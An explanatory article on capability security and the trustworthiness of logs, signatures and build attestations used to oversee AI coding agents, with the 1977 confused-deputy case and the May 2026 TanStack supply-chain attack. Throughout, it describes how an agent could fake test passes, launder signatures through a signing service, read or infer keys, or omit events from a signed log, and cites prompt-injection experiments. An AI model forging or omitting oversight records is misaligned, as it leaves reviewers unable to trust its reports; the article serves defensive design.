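# Capability Security and the Records Used to Oversee AI Agents

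## Oversight records and the credentials behind them

Capability security is an approach in which a program can use a file, a service or another program only if it holds an unforgeable reference to that particular thing. The reference, called a capability, both names the resource and permits its use. (The word does not refer here to an AI model's skill.) *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) traces the model to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. The approach matters for AI agents because people check what agents did by reading logs, transcripts, approvals, test results, and signed statements about how a piece of software was built. An agent that can run code works close to the systems that produce these records. How far people can trust a record therefore depends partly on whether the agent could have reached the keys, tokens and write permissions used to create or change it.

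An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the state of its environment, reasons about what to do next, and acts by making a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command" or "edit this file". The result becomes the next observation.

The model only produces text, so ordinary software has to do the rest. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an Anthropic engineering post about a hosted agent service, defines the two main parts. The harness is the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls, and the sandbox is the environment where the model can run code and edit files. The harness usually writes the log as well.

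### A log with three entries

Suppose a company has a coding agent fix a bug in the way its software handles dates. The agent finishes, and the log looks like this:

| No. | Entry | Where the content came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edited the file that handles dates | The harness copied it from the model's tool call |
| 2 | Ran the test suite: 212 passed, 0 failed | A test program printed it inside the sandbox, and the harness copied the output |
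| 3 | Submitted the change for review | The harness copied it from the tool call and the code host's reply |

A signing service then signs the log with the company's key. A human reviewer checks the signature, sees that the tests passed, and accepts the change.

The harness could have copied "212 passed" accurately from a real test run. But the test program ran in the sandbox, on files the agent was allowed to edit, so the agent could have weakened the tests or replaced the test program with one that only prints a pass. Any program with write permission on the log file could also have added the line afterwards. The signature could have come from any program able to use the company's key, and there may be more of these programs than the company thinks.

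### Hash chains and signatures

Two standard techniques protect a log like this one. The more basic is the hash chain. A hash function turns an input of any length into a number of fixed length, the hash, in such a way that changing one character of the input gives a completely different number. Finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible in practice. To chain the log, the harness computes the hash of each entry together with the hash before it:

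- h1 = hash of (a fixed starting value, 1, entry 1)
- h2 = hash of (h1, 2, entry 2)
- h3 = hash of (h2, 3, entry 3)

The authorization service in *aiAuthZ* (2026) runs on a different machine from the agent and builds its log in this way. A checking function recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break.

Suppose three tests failed, and somebody later changes entry 2 to "212 passed, 0 failed". The checker recomputes h2, gets a different value from the stored one, and reports a break at row 2. The forger can repair that by storing the new h2, but then row 3 no longer matches, because its hash was computed from the old h2. So the forger recomputes h3 too. The chain is now consistent again, and recomputing the hashes won't expose the change. It can be detected only by comparing the new h3 with a copy of the original, kept somewhere the forger cannot write. *aiAuthZ* has a second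 function that returns the latest hash so that the operator can store it in an outside medium that accepts additions but not edits. Cutting entries off the end raises the same problem, since the first two rows form a valid chain without the third.

By itself, a hash chain proves only that the entries are consistent with each other. It exposes a partial edit, but a forger can rewrite this entire log with two hash computations.

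A digital signature ties the chain to a key. The signer has two numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. It uses h3 and the private key to compute a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against h3, but producing a signature that passes the check is infeasible without the private key. Because h3 depends on all three entries, one signature covers the whole log. The forger can still rewrite the chain, but can't produce a valid signature for the new h3.

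The check shows only that some program that could use the private key signed exactly this log, and that nobody has changed the log since. It does not show whether 212 tests ran, whether the signing service looked at the entries, or who asked for the signature.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the protection of agent logs on four levels: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Higher levels protect logs better, but even the highest doesn't determine who controls the signing key. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if a company runs the audit log inside its own systems, outsiders still have to trust the company. Likewise, if a harness signs its own log with a key it holds, the reviewer has to trust the harness and anything that can access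 its internals.

### How an agent could come by a forged record

To forge a signed log, an agent has to get false content signed with the private key. The simplest way is to read the key, which is a credential, meaning a secret or token that lets its holder act or sign as someone. A credential is often stored in a file or passed by the operating system to every program it starts. If the signing key for the example log sits in the same container as the agent's code, any code the model writes can read it and sign a different log. An early version of Anthropic's service had a similar exposure, because model-generated code ran beside access tokens.

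The agent might also infer the credential without ever seeing it. Miller and Shapiro observe that a private key is only a number, and that access to numbers is "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". A program that can work out the number has the key, whatever the file permissions are. How serious this is depends on the credential. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), counted 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. A computer trying a million a second gets through all of them in under half a second. A random 256-bit key has roughly 10^77 possible values, and nobody will find it by search. The realistic danger is a carelessly made credential, such as a default password or a token built from a date and a user name.

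In laundering, the agent gets the credential's rightful holder to apply it to content or an action that the agent chose. Suppose the signing service signs any log file that appears in a certain folder, and the agent can write to that folder. The agent can then get a valid signature on a false log without ever touching the key.

Laundering is a case of what security researchers call the confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own authority for a party that lacks it. In the original example, a compiler overwrote a billing file. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) distinguishes this threat to multi-agent systems from token theft, in which an attacker steals a credential and replays it from elsewhere. A confused deputy is entitled to the authority it uses, but uses it in a way no one intended. In that paper, the deputy is an agent misled by an outsider. When a record is forged, the deputy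 may instead be a signing service misled by the agent. Locking the key in a vault protects well against theft, but poorly against laundering if the vault signs whatever it receives.

An agent can make a record misleading without any credential by leaving an event out. If the agent in the example also deleted a customer's file by a route that the harness does not record, the log still holds three true entries and the signature still verifies. Zhao (2026) turns this into a short proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two histories of the same period. In one, the agent did only permitted things. In the other, it did the same things plus a forbidden one, which it left out of its log. The log, the chain and the signature are identical in both histories, so no rule that uses only the log can distinguish them.

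Auditors have long distinguished whether the recorded events occurred from whether the books are complete. Hash chains and signatures protect integrity, which is narrower than either and means only that nobody has changed the entries since they were written. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hash-chained recorder for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal because the recorder cannot guarantee that every event reaches it.

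An agent can also write something false into a log it is authorized to write to. The doctored test program does this indirectly by printing "212 passed", which the harness copies into the log. The chain then protects the false entry as well as it would a true one. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications. Catching omissions or fabrications requires another source of information, such as a record of the same events that neither the agent nor its harness can write to.

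### Manipulated, mistaken or acting for its own ends

An agent could produce a false record for different reasons. One is that somebody else may have manipulated it, most likely through prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that developers put their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt, and that current language models enforce no boundary between the two. In his example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV instructing the model to approve it for interview. The model may comply. This is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never deals with the system directly. Siu and colleagues reserve "direct" for cases where an authorized user's own prompt conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, such as the developer's.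 David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem, so he advises developers to limit what the system can do when an attack succeeds.

The agent may also make a mistake. It might delete the log while clearing disk space, or run an old copy of the tests and report a pass for code that those tests never ran. Or it may be acting for its own ends. For instance, a model whose training rewarded passing tests might produce the line that counts as a pass by any available means.

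Each time, the reviewer of the example log has to ask whether code in the sandbox could have read the key, worked it out, or got the signing service to use it. An agent's motive probably affects how hard it looks for a way to do this and how well it hides the result, but not where the key is. Official guidance tends to treat these matters separately. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's ASD's ACSC issued with five partner agencies, has separate headings for privilege, behaviour and accountability risks, although a forged record can involve all three at once.

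### Ambient authority, least authority and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in computers, and two of them directly affect who can forge a log. One is least privilege, the rule that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This rule limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, and it shortens investigations because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

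Miller and Shapiro think the principle is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters for laundering. They separate permission, meaning what a program may do directly to the things it can reach, from authority, meaning everything it can bring about, including through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission. The agent is in Bob's position. It may not have permission to read the signing key, but if the signing service signs on request, the agent has the authority to get signatures. A company that checked only file permissions would find nothing wrong. The stricter rule of least authority covers everything the agent can cause, so applying it means examining the signing service's behaviour too.

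Most computers make even the weaker rule hard to follow, because they run on ambient authority. The term came after Saltzer and Schroeder. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) define it as authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and compare it to a building without keys, where each door opens by itself for the people allowed through. On Unix systems, for example, a program asks to open a file by name, and the request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program runs under. Coding agents commonly inherit ambient authority over files, credentials and the network when somebody installs them, according to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026).

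Miller and Shapiro show the alternative with two Unix commands that both copy a file. With `cp`, the user types two file names and the command receives them as plain text. It has to open the files itself, so it needs the power to open any file the user might name. With `cat` and two redirection symbols, the user's command shell opens both files beforehand and passes along two open references. Those references are all that `cat` needs. (On an ordinary system it still runs with the user's full authority, which is their complaint.)

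A company could treat the test program in the example the same way, giving it one reference for reading the source code and another for adding lines to a results file. The program would then have no way to reach the signing key. Unlike keys and tokens, these references are kept apart from ordinary data by the operating system, so a program can use one but can't copy it out as text or guess it. The test program could still add a false line to the results file, because the company gave it permission to add lines.

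Complete mediation, the other principle from 1975, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A signing service does this if it approves an agent's session in the morning and then signs everything from it until evening. Complete mediation can also help capture events that the agent omits, because a checkpoint can record them if every consequential action has to pass through it and there is no way around it.

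Saltzer and Schroeder also considered compromise recording, which relies on records of tampering in place of prevention. They gave the example of a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get at the papers, but the next person to open the cabinet will see the damage. They had doubts about the computer version, because a clever attacker could undo a record of tampering stored inside the machine.

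## A compiler that overwrote a billing file

Around 1977, a user of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, got a compiler to overwrite the file that held the company's billing records. The operating system allowed the compiler to change that file, but not the user. Norm Hardy describes the case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), calling it "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details. The term "confused deputy" comes from this case.

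### One program with two sources of authority

A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can run. Tymshare kept its FORTRAN compiler in a directory named SYSX, and the trouble built up in stages:

1. Tymshare's engineers changed the compiler so that it counted how often people used each feature of the language. It wrote the counts to a file in SYSX named STAT.
2. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.
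3. The compiler could also produce debugging output. A user who wanted this typed the name of a file to receive it.
4. The billing file, BILL, was in SYSX as well. A user learned its name and typed it as the destination for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a license for SYSX and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

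Hardy doesn't explain why the user chose that name. Nobody stole a password or got around a check, and the compiler worked as programmed. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the user had no permission to write to BILL but had the authority to get it overwritten. An investigator who asked which program had written to the file would have found the compiler, which was allowed to write in that directory.

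### Why checking names and identities did not help

Hardy considers several repairs to the compiler. It could have refused to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused to write to any file in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to files there, and the name SYSX did not exist when that part of the code was written. A check for BILL alone would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote debugging output was correct until the engineers gave the compiler a license, which made that code wrong even though nobody had changed it.

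The other place for a repair was the operating system, which had two identities to check, the compiler's and the user's. It could combine them in four simple ways:

| Who must have permission | Statistics to STAT (should succeed) | Debugging output to the user's own file (should succeed) | Debugging output to BILL (should fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compiler | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| The user | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
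| Both | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Either | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Tymshare's system worked as the last row describes. Every row gives the wrong result in at least one case, because the right result depends on why the compiler is opening the file, and neither identity contains that information.

If the compiler's permission to write in SYSX had covered only STAT, BILL would have been safe. But a user could still have typed STAT as the destination, and the compiler would have overwritten the statistics. As an exercise, Hardy asks readers to show that access lists, which record who may use each file, don't solve the problem. He hints that STAT needs protection too.

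Tymshare's repair was to add a system call that let a program "switch hats", or state which of its two authorities it was using. The compiler could then open the debugging file on the user's authority, so a request for BILL would fail. This dealt with the compiler, but other programs turned out to need more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing. The last time Hardy wrote them out, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors".

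Gallo (2026) formalizes the case in *Proof-of-Continuity*. A privilege is a pair of an operation and a resource, such as (write, BILL). A confused deputy occurs when the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, and the deputy exercises it as a consequence of the user's request. Read literally, this definition also makes the compiler a confused deputy when it writes to STAT, which the user couldn't write to either. Gallo therefore also requires that the request designate the target and that the requester not be entitled to cause the action. A bank customer can't edit the bank's ledger but is entitled to cause a payment, so a payment service that updates the ledger on request isn't confused.

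### The same case with capabilities

In the capability version, the system's operators give the compiler a reference to STAT, and a user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a reference to the file where that output should go. The compiler uses the operators' reference to write statistics and the user's reference to write debugging output, and it never handles file names. The user can't make the compiler damage BILL or STAT, because the user has no reference to either file and typing a file's name doesn't provide one.

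Naming the file and having permission to write to it now travel together, so the operating system no longer has to work out whose permission applies. This is the object-capability model, in which each reference points to one object and the holder can use that object only through the operations it offers. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), which replays the compiler case for an audience that builds AI agents, lists three ways for a program to acquire a reference:

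- **Creation:** the program made the object, as when a user creates a new output file.
- **Transfer:** another program that held the reference passed it on, as when the user hands the compiler the output file.
- **Endowment:** the program started out with the reference, as the compiler does with STAT.

Miller and colleagues add the condition that Alice can pass Bob a reference to Carol only if Alice already holds references to both Bob and Carol. References therefore spread only along existing connections. To find out which programs could ever gain the ability to write to BILL, someone could start with the programs that hold a reference to it and trace the connections outward. With file names and access lists, they would need to know what every licensed program does with the names users type.

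References can also be combined. Semgrep gives the example of a single reference that uses a camera, a location sensor, a clock and a signing key to produce signed photographs with the time and place. The holder can take these photographs but can't get at the key. A company could do the same for an agent's log, with a reference that adds an entry and signs it but doesn't let the holder use the key for anything else.

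None of this makes a program immune to confusion. Miller and colleagues point out that a program holding several capabilities might try each of them until one works, which brings back the compiler's problem. Software that connects an agent to many services can easily have the same problem. Semgrep describes a client connected to a file server, a database, an email server and a command shell. Every tool is available to the model at all times, so an instruction hidden in an email can trigger a shell command.

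### Objections to the model

When Miller and colleagues wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, many security researchers believed that capabilities offered nothing new or had crippling faults. The paper argues against three such beliefs.

Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities are not equivalent to access lists. The belief that they are comes from a textbook diagram, the access matrix. It has a row for each user or program and a column for each resource, and each cell shows what that user or program may do with that resource. An access list stores a column and a capability list stores a row, so the two seem to hold the same information. Their objection is that the matrix is a snapshot. It leaves out how the cells may change, and systems with identical snapshots can have very different rules for change.

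It also leaves out how a program specifies which resource to use. Under access lists, programs need a separate system of names for files, and Hardy's user exploited this separation. The lists also need names for users, which somebody has to keep up to date. In practice, designers therefore list whole user accounts, and every program a person starts gets that person's full row. Capability systems give each running program its own row.

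Another belief was that capability systems can't enforce confinement, meaning they can't stop authority from spreading. It goes back to a 1984 argument by Boebert, which uses two levels of secrecy. Bob works at the upper level, so he may read lower-level files but must not write to them, in case he leaks secrets. Alice works at the lower level and holds a capability to write to a lower-level file. She stores that capability in the file itself. Bob reads the file, picks up the capability, and can now copy secrets into it. Gong later cited this argument as proof that a classic capability system can't confine anything.

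The attack works only if a program can put a capability anywhere it can put data. Miller and colleagues answer that nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so Bob could read the whole file without obtaining a capability from it. They cite a formal verification that systems with separate controls on data and capabilities can enforce confinement. Wallach and others had correctly objected that any two programs able to exchange references can share their powers without the system's involvement, but the system can prevent this by never connecting them.

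Access given through a capability can be revoked, which critics also denied. Once Bob has a direct reference to Carol, even Carol's creator can't take it back. Alice can plan for this by instead giving Bob a reference to a forwarder, a small object that passes his messages on to Carol and that Alice can turn off. When she does, Bob keeps his reference but can no longer use it to reach Carol, and neither can anyone he shared it with. Redell described this method in 1974. A company could use it to let an agent reach a signing service for the length of one task, although signatures made before the forwarder was turned off would stay valid.

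The answers on confinement and revocation depend on a particular meaning of "capability". Miller and colleagues accept that both criticisms are correct if capabilities behave like metal keys, which the holder can copy and give to anyone. They reply that the major capability systems never worked that way. Some newer designs for agents do work that way. Semgrep's proposal leaves the format open and lists several kinds of signed token that a program can copy as text. Boebert's attack works again with such tokens, since one agent can write a token to a file and another can read it.

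Gallo reaches a related conclusion. Using an object capability binds the permission to the request for a single step, which rules out the compiler case. A token that a program keeps and presents later loses that connection, so the program can apply it to a request unrelated to the original grant.

### Guessing a reference

Systems make capabilities unforgeable in two quite different ways, and the choice determines whether an agent could work one out.

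In an operating system that protects references, a program never sees the reference itself, only something like "item 3", which is a position in a table that the kernel (the core of the operating system) keeps for that program alone. If the program asks for item 4, it gets whatever it already holds there or an error. A language can give the same protection. According to Endo, an open-source framework for running untrusted JavaScript, a JavaScript program can't obtain a useful reference by guessing an address. With either kind of protection, a model can't find more references by guessing, however well it reasons.

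This protection applies only within one machine or one language. Between computers, Endo uses large random numbers sent over encrypted connections, and anyone who has an object's number can use the object. Miller and colleagues call systems built wholly on this idea password capability systems. A signing service will often run on a different machine from the agent, so a capability for it will probably be a secret number like this.

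A good secret number is still safe from guessing. A random 128-bit token has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A program that tried a billion values every second, far more than most online services would accept, would make about 3.2 × 10^16 attempts in a year. Its chance of hitting one particular token would be about 1 in 10^22. If a million tokens were valid and any of them would do, the chance would still be about 1 in 10^16.

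That calculation assumes that every bit is random. If the program could predict 96 of the 128 bits, only 32 would remain, and it could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values in just over four seconds. *SES*, the component of Endo that enforces the restrictions, withholds JavaScript's ordinary random number generator from untrusted programs, because programs that share it can use it to eavesdrop on each other.

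Copying a token is probably a bigger danger than guessing one. A token is text, so it can appear in an error message, a configuration file or a model's input, where an agent can read it and then use it.

### Confinement and covert channels

Copying a secret requires a route from the program that has it to the program that receives it. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, examined how many such routes a computer contains. He imagined a customer who runs a service written by somebody else, gives it confidential data, and wants to be sure that none of the data reaches the service's owner.

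Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the service can write and its owner can later read. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service has to produce anyway. His example is the bill, because the owner must receive a copy and the service could encode information in the amounts. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For instance, a service might change the speed of the whole system, and another program could detect the change.

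Forbidding the service to call any other program would be a complete remedy, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. He proposed instead that any program the service calls must be either trusted or confined too. The customer should also determine in advance what goes into the bill and the covert channels. For example, a customer can calculate the bill from a published price list, and the service can reject the job if it does not accept the amount. The operating system would then have to keep the service's effect on the machine to the agreed pattern, perhaps by slowing the service down. Since this could take substantial resources, Lampson suggested that some customers might accept a limit on how much information leaks. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner's 1975 reply concluded that systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but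 that closing covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably.

A limit on leakage protects large secrets better than small ones. A channel that carries one bit per second would need centuries to leak a large database, but it would leak a 256-bit signing key in a little over four minutes. A kernel-protected reference can't leak this way because the program can't read it as bits, although the program that holds it could still act on instructions that arrive through such a channel. A company that wants to keep an agent from signing its own log is therefore safer keeping the key out of every program the agent can influence than relying on those programs not to leak it.

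### Code that runs outside the enforcing layer

All these guarantees come from some piece of software that refuses to let programs obtain references in any other way. In Endo that software is SES, which puts ordinary JavaScript into a restricted mode. Endo's demonstration program, the Pet Dæmon, runs confined plugins and lets people send and receive capabilities under names of their own choosing. Code written by an AI agent could run as a guest in the same kind of confinement. The lines below follow a pattern from Hardened JavaScript, the documentation site for the restricted mode, and let an agent's code add test results to a list:

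```js
lockdown();
const results = [];
const guest = new Compartment({
  globals: harden({
    addResult: line => { results.push(String(line)); }
  })
});
guest.evaluate(agentCode);
```

Calling `lockdown` freezes JavaScript's built-in objects so that the agent's code can't replace them with altered versions. `Compartment` creates an environment with no access to files, the network or a clock, and `harden` freezes the one function that the host program passes in, `addResult`. The agent's code can call `addResult` any number of times, but it can't read, change or delete earlier entries because it has no reference to the list that the function adds to.

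SES comes with a list of things that must be sound for this to hold, including the hardware, the operating system, the JavaScript engine, any attached debugger, and any JavaScript that ran in the same environment before `lockdown`. Three engineers spent four weeks assessing SES in June 2021 and found no previously unknown vulnerabilities. Even when everything works, guest code can use unlimited memory or loop forever. An endless loop stops every other program that shares the process, including any logger.

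Suppose the host adds one more function, which runs shell commands, because the agent needs to install packages and run tests. The shell is a separate program that isn't written in JavaScript, so `lockdown` has no effect on it, and it opens files by name with the permissions of the user's account. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) write that an unrestricted command can use those permissions to reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's version history, and install software. If the user's account can read the signing key, so can the shell, even though no guest received a reference to the key. The guarantee still holds for the JavaScript code, but it no longer protects the log.

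*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability safety from capability completeness. Capability safety means that code can't forge a capability or use one without declaring it. Capability completeness means that capabilities govern every effect that matters for safety. A shell preserves capability safety but breaks completeness, because its commands can have such effects outside the control of capabilities.

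Odersky and colleagues' own system, TACIT, has the agent write its actions as programs in the language Scala, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. To test it, they gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets and tried to extract the secrets through planted instructions and direct requests. Each model went through 131 trials with the protection and 131 without. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 of the unprotected trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11, while no secret appeared in any agent's output when the protection was on. This is good evidence that the protection works for code the compiler checks. The researchers say that an external process escapes those checks, and that safety then depends on the list of commands the agent may run.

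Such a list is weaker than it looks. Bouras and colleagues note that pytest, a common Python test runner, loads and runs code from the project. An agent that may edit the project and run pytest can therefore run almost any code it wants, with whatever permissions pytest has. A company can contain this by isolating the whole process at the operating-system level, as some hosted coding agents do. Hardy had warned that systems that add capabilities on top of traditional mechanisms sometimes lose more from the combined disadvantages than they gain from the combined advantages. A JavaScript compartment that can also run shell commands seems to be a fair example.

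### Authority that a program was right to have

Even a complete enforcing layer doesn't stop a program from misusing the access it has. The repaired compiler can no longer touch BILL, but it can still write false counts to STAT, since writing to STAT is its job. Likewise, the agent's code can pass a false test result to `addResult`.

Bouras and colleagues measured something close to this with CapScope, which gives each of several cooperating agents its own list of permitted actions and checks every tool call against it. They don't present it as an object-capability system, because the model still names files with text. They planted instructions in small Python projects that the agents had to repair. With ambient authority, the agents carried out the planted action in 47 of 75 runs. With CapScope, they did so in 3. CapScope checked the calls in those three runs, but the agents had permission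 for the action, either because someone had drawn the permission too broadly or because the planted text had influenced which permissions the agent was given.

Better permissions would probably have stopped those three runs, but they can't prevent a false test result. In Gallo's notation a privilege is an operation and a resource, so a policy can allow an agent to add entries to a particular log but can't require the entries to be true. Lampson distinguished this problem from leakage in 1973. A service may "not perform as advertised", and he knew of no general technical solution short of certifying the program. He took some comfort in the cheated customer having the wrong output as evidence, but that evidence is of little use to a reviewer who can't tell that a log is false.

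## Valid build attestations on malicious packages, May 2026

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 JavaScript packages belonging to TanStack, an open-source project. Each version came with a validly signed statement that tied it to TanStack's own release process, so a user who checked the signatures would have found nothing wrong.

The attackers were people, not AI agents. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP, and *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) reports the arrest of two of its operators in August. Anyone can enter any author name in a commit (a saved change to source code). The attackers used the name "claude" on a malicious commit, and TanStack's *Postmortem* describes that identity as fabricated.

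The case still matters for AI agents because the attackers' code got its power from running inside a build job, and coding agents can run in build jobs too.

### What a build attestation contains

Someone who installs a package usually can't tell from the finished file how it was built. Build provenance is a record of which system built the file, from which source code, and by what process. A signed provenance record is called a build attestation. songmu (2026), in *GitHub Actions上で証明書を付与するサプライチェーン構築*, compares it to a certificate of origin.

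TanStack builds its packages on GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs on GitHub's machines. A file called a workflow defines the jobs and their steps. Kurmi reproduces the provenance from one of the malicious packages, which included these details:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Builder | A machine hosted by GitHub |
| Source repository | TanStack/router |
| Branch | main |
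| Workflow | The project's release workflow |
| Run | Number 25691781302, first attempt |

An attestation also contains a hash of the package, so nobody can attach it to a different file. Every value in the table was correct. The release workflow ran on GitHub's machines from the main branch, and that run produced the malicious package.

### Short-lived identity tokens

JavaScript developers publish packages on a registry called npm, which GitHub owns. A project used to store a long-lived npm token with its build service, and the release job used the token to publish. azu (2025), in *npm Trusted PublishingでOIDCを使ってトークンレスでCIからnpmパッケージを公開する*, lists the drawbacks. Such a token can leak into a log, it works until somebody revokes it, and it often permits more than the job needs. Since July 2025, npm has offered every project an alternative called trusted publishing, which works roughly like this:

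1. The maintainers tell npm which repository and workflow may publish a package.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues the job an identity token. This is a short signed text that states which repository and workflow the job belongs to, and it soon expires.
3. The job presents the token to npm, which compares it with the maintainers' settings and accepts the package.
4. The job also presents the token to Sigstore, a public signing service, and receives a short-lived certificate for signing the attestation.

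The project no longer has a long-lived key that someone could steal, but the identity token serves the same purpose until it expires. Like the secret numbers that represent capabilities between computers, the token is plain text that anyone who has it can use.

The permission to request a token also covers the whole job. TanStack points out that any code in the workflow can obtain a token that can publish packages. This is ambient authority, since TanStack's tests ran with the same permission as the publishing step even though they didn't need to publish anything. A maintainer could follow least authority more closely by running the tests in one job, publishing from another, and granting the permission only to the second.

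### SLSA Build Levels

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a framework for grading how well a build process protects its provenance. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What forging the provenance takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Not applicable |
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be unsigned | Almost nothing |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
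| 3 | The platform also isolates builds and protects its signing secrets | A vulnerability that most attackers couldn't exploit |

Level 2 is useful against impostors, because someone who registers a package with a confusingly similar name can't produce provenance from a repository they don't control.

Level 3 adds two controls. One run must not be able to influence another, even within the same project, and the build steps that a project defines must not be able to reach the secret material used to sign the provenance. The platform observes the build from outside, whereas at Level 2 the provenance can come from inside the environment where the project's own code runs. The key that signs an agent's log needs the same protection as the key that signs the provenance.

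### Two failed runs and 84 packages

Shortly after 19:15 UTC, a TanStack maintainer merged a legitimate fix, which started the release workflow. Another merge started it again. The times below come from TanStack:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Run started | 19:15:44 | 19:16:22 |
| npm received malicious packages | 19:20:39 | 19:26:14 |
| Run ended in failure | 19:20:47 | 19:26:20 |

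During these runs, hostile code inside the release job obtained the job's short-lived identity token, which the attackers used to publish directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the tests before it had failed. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) confirms that npm accepted the packages under TanStack's legitimate publishing identity and that the attackers had not modified the release workflow.

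The packages stole credentials from the computers of people who installed them, then used those credentials to infect other projects. The attack eventually affected more than 170 packages. It also reached Grafana Labs. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes the ransom incident that followed, but the company found no unauthorized access to its customers' production systems.

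The attackers stole a token and used it to get npm and Sigstore to apply their own authority to content the attackers had chosen. Both services followed their rules. The token was genuine, and it did not identify which program in the job had sent it. Its short lifetime made no difference because the attackers used it before the job finished.

A coding agent that can run code in a release job is in the same position. If the job can request an identity token, so can any command the agent runs, whatever its reason for running it. If the agent published a package that didn't match the reviewed source, the attestation would still correctly give the company's repository, workflow and run, and a reviewer who relied on it would accept the package. A company could avoid this by keeping the token in a credential proxy, a service outside the agent's sandbox, as long as the proxy didn't publish whatever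 the agent sent it.

### The claim of valid Level 3 attestations

Kurmi reported on the day of the attack that the packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". Other reports repeated this claim, which seemed to mean that attackers had beaten the highest level of the standard.

SLSA published a correction saying that the signatures were valid, but that npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2 and the platform that ran the builds did not provide Level 3 isolation. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its definition of Level 3 supports the correction. Level 3 requires that build steps have no access to the signing secret, and code running in these build steps obtained a token that was enough to get a signing certificate.

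The mistake is easy to make because a level describes the build platform, which checking a signature doesn't test. Two attestations can have the same format and pass the same check even if only one comes from a Level 3 builder, so a user has to find out separately how the builder works.

Kurmi's post also contains evidence for the correction. According to his analysis, the malware assembled provenance statements itself and then had them signed. The facts in them were accurate, but no outside observer had recorded them. Kurmi also warns that provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package, not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended.

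### What Level 3 would have stopped

According to SLSA, a Level 3 platform would have blocked this attack at two points. The attackers first ran their code in a less trusted job, and isolation would have kept that job from affecting the release. Even if that code had reached the release job, it could not have obtained the signing identity.

SLSA Level 3 protects the secrets used to sign provenance, which may differ from the publishing credentials. If hostile code had reached only a publishing credential, it could still have uploaded malicious packages, but without valid attestations. Only users who required an attestation from the right builder would have been safe. SLSA does not cover the workflow settings that first let the attackers' code run.

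Level 3 also does not help when the source code itself is malicious. Suppose an attacker submits a convincing change with a hidden flaw, and a maintainer merges it. A Level 3 builder compiles the source, observes the process from outside, and signs an accurate attestation with a key that nobody else has accessed, but the package is still malicious. An agent with permission to change the source could introduce the same kind of flaw without accessing any credentials.

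SLSA addresses this by requiring other evidence besides the build attestation. Version 1.2 has a Source Track, which records how each change entered the source code, including who was involved and whether the project's review rules were in force. A company could refuse any package that lacks this record. An attacker would then have to get past the reviewers too, although the record can't show how carefully they read the change.

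Projects on GitHub can reach Level 3, and songmu thinks it is fairly easy with the right setup. The build must run in a shared, reusable workflow instead of one written for each project. According to SLSA, this moves trust from individual developers to whoever controls the shared workflow. An agent with write access to that workflow could affect the provenance of every project that used it, so the workflow needs stricter protection than an ordinary project.

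### The run status as independent evidence

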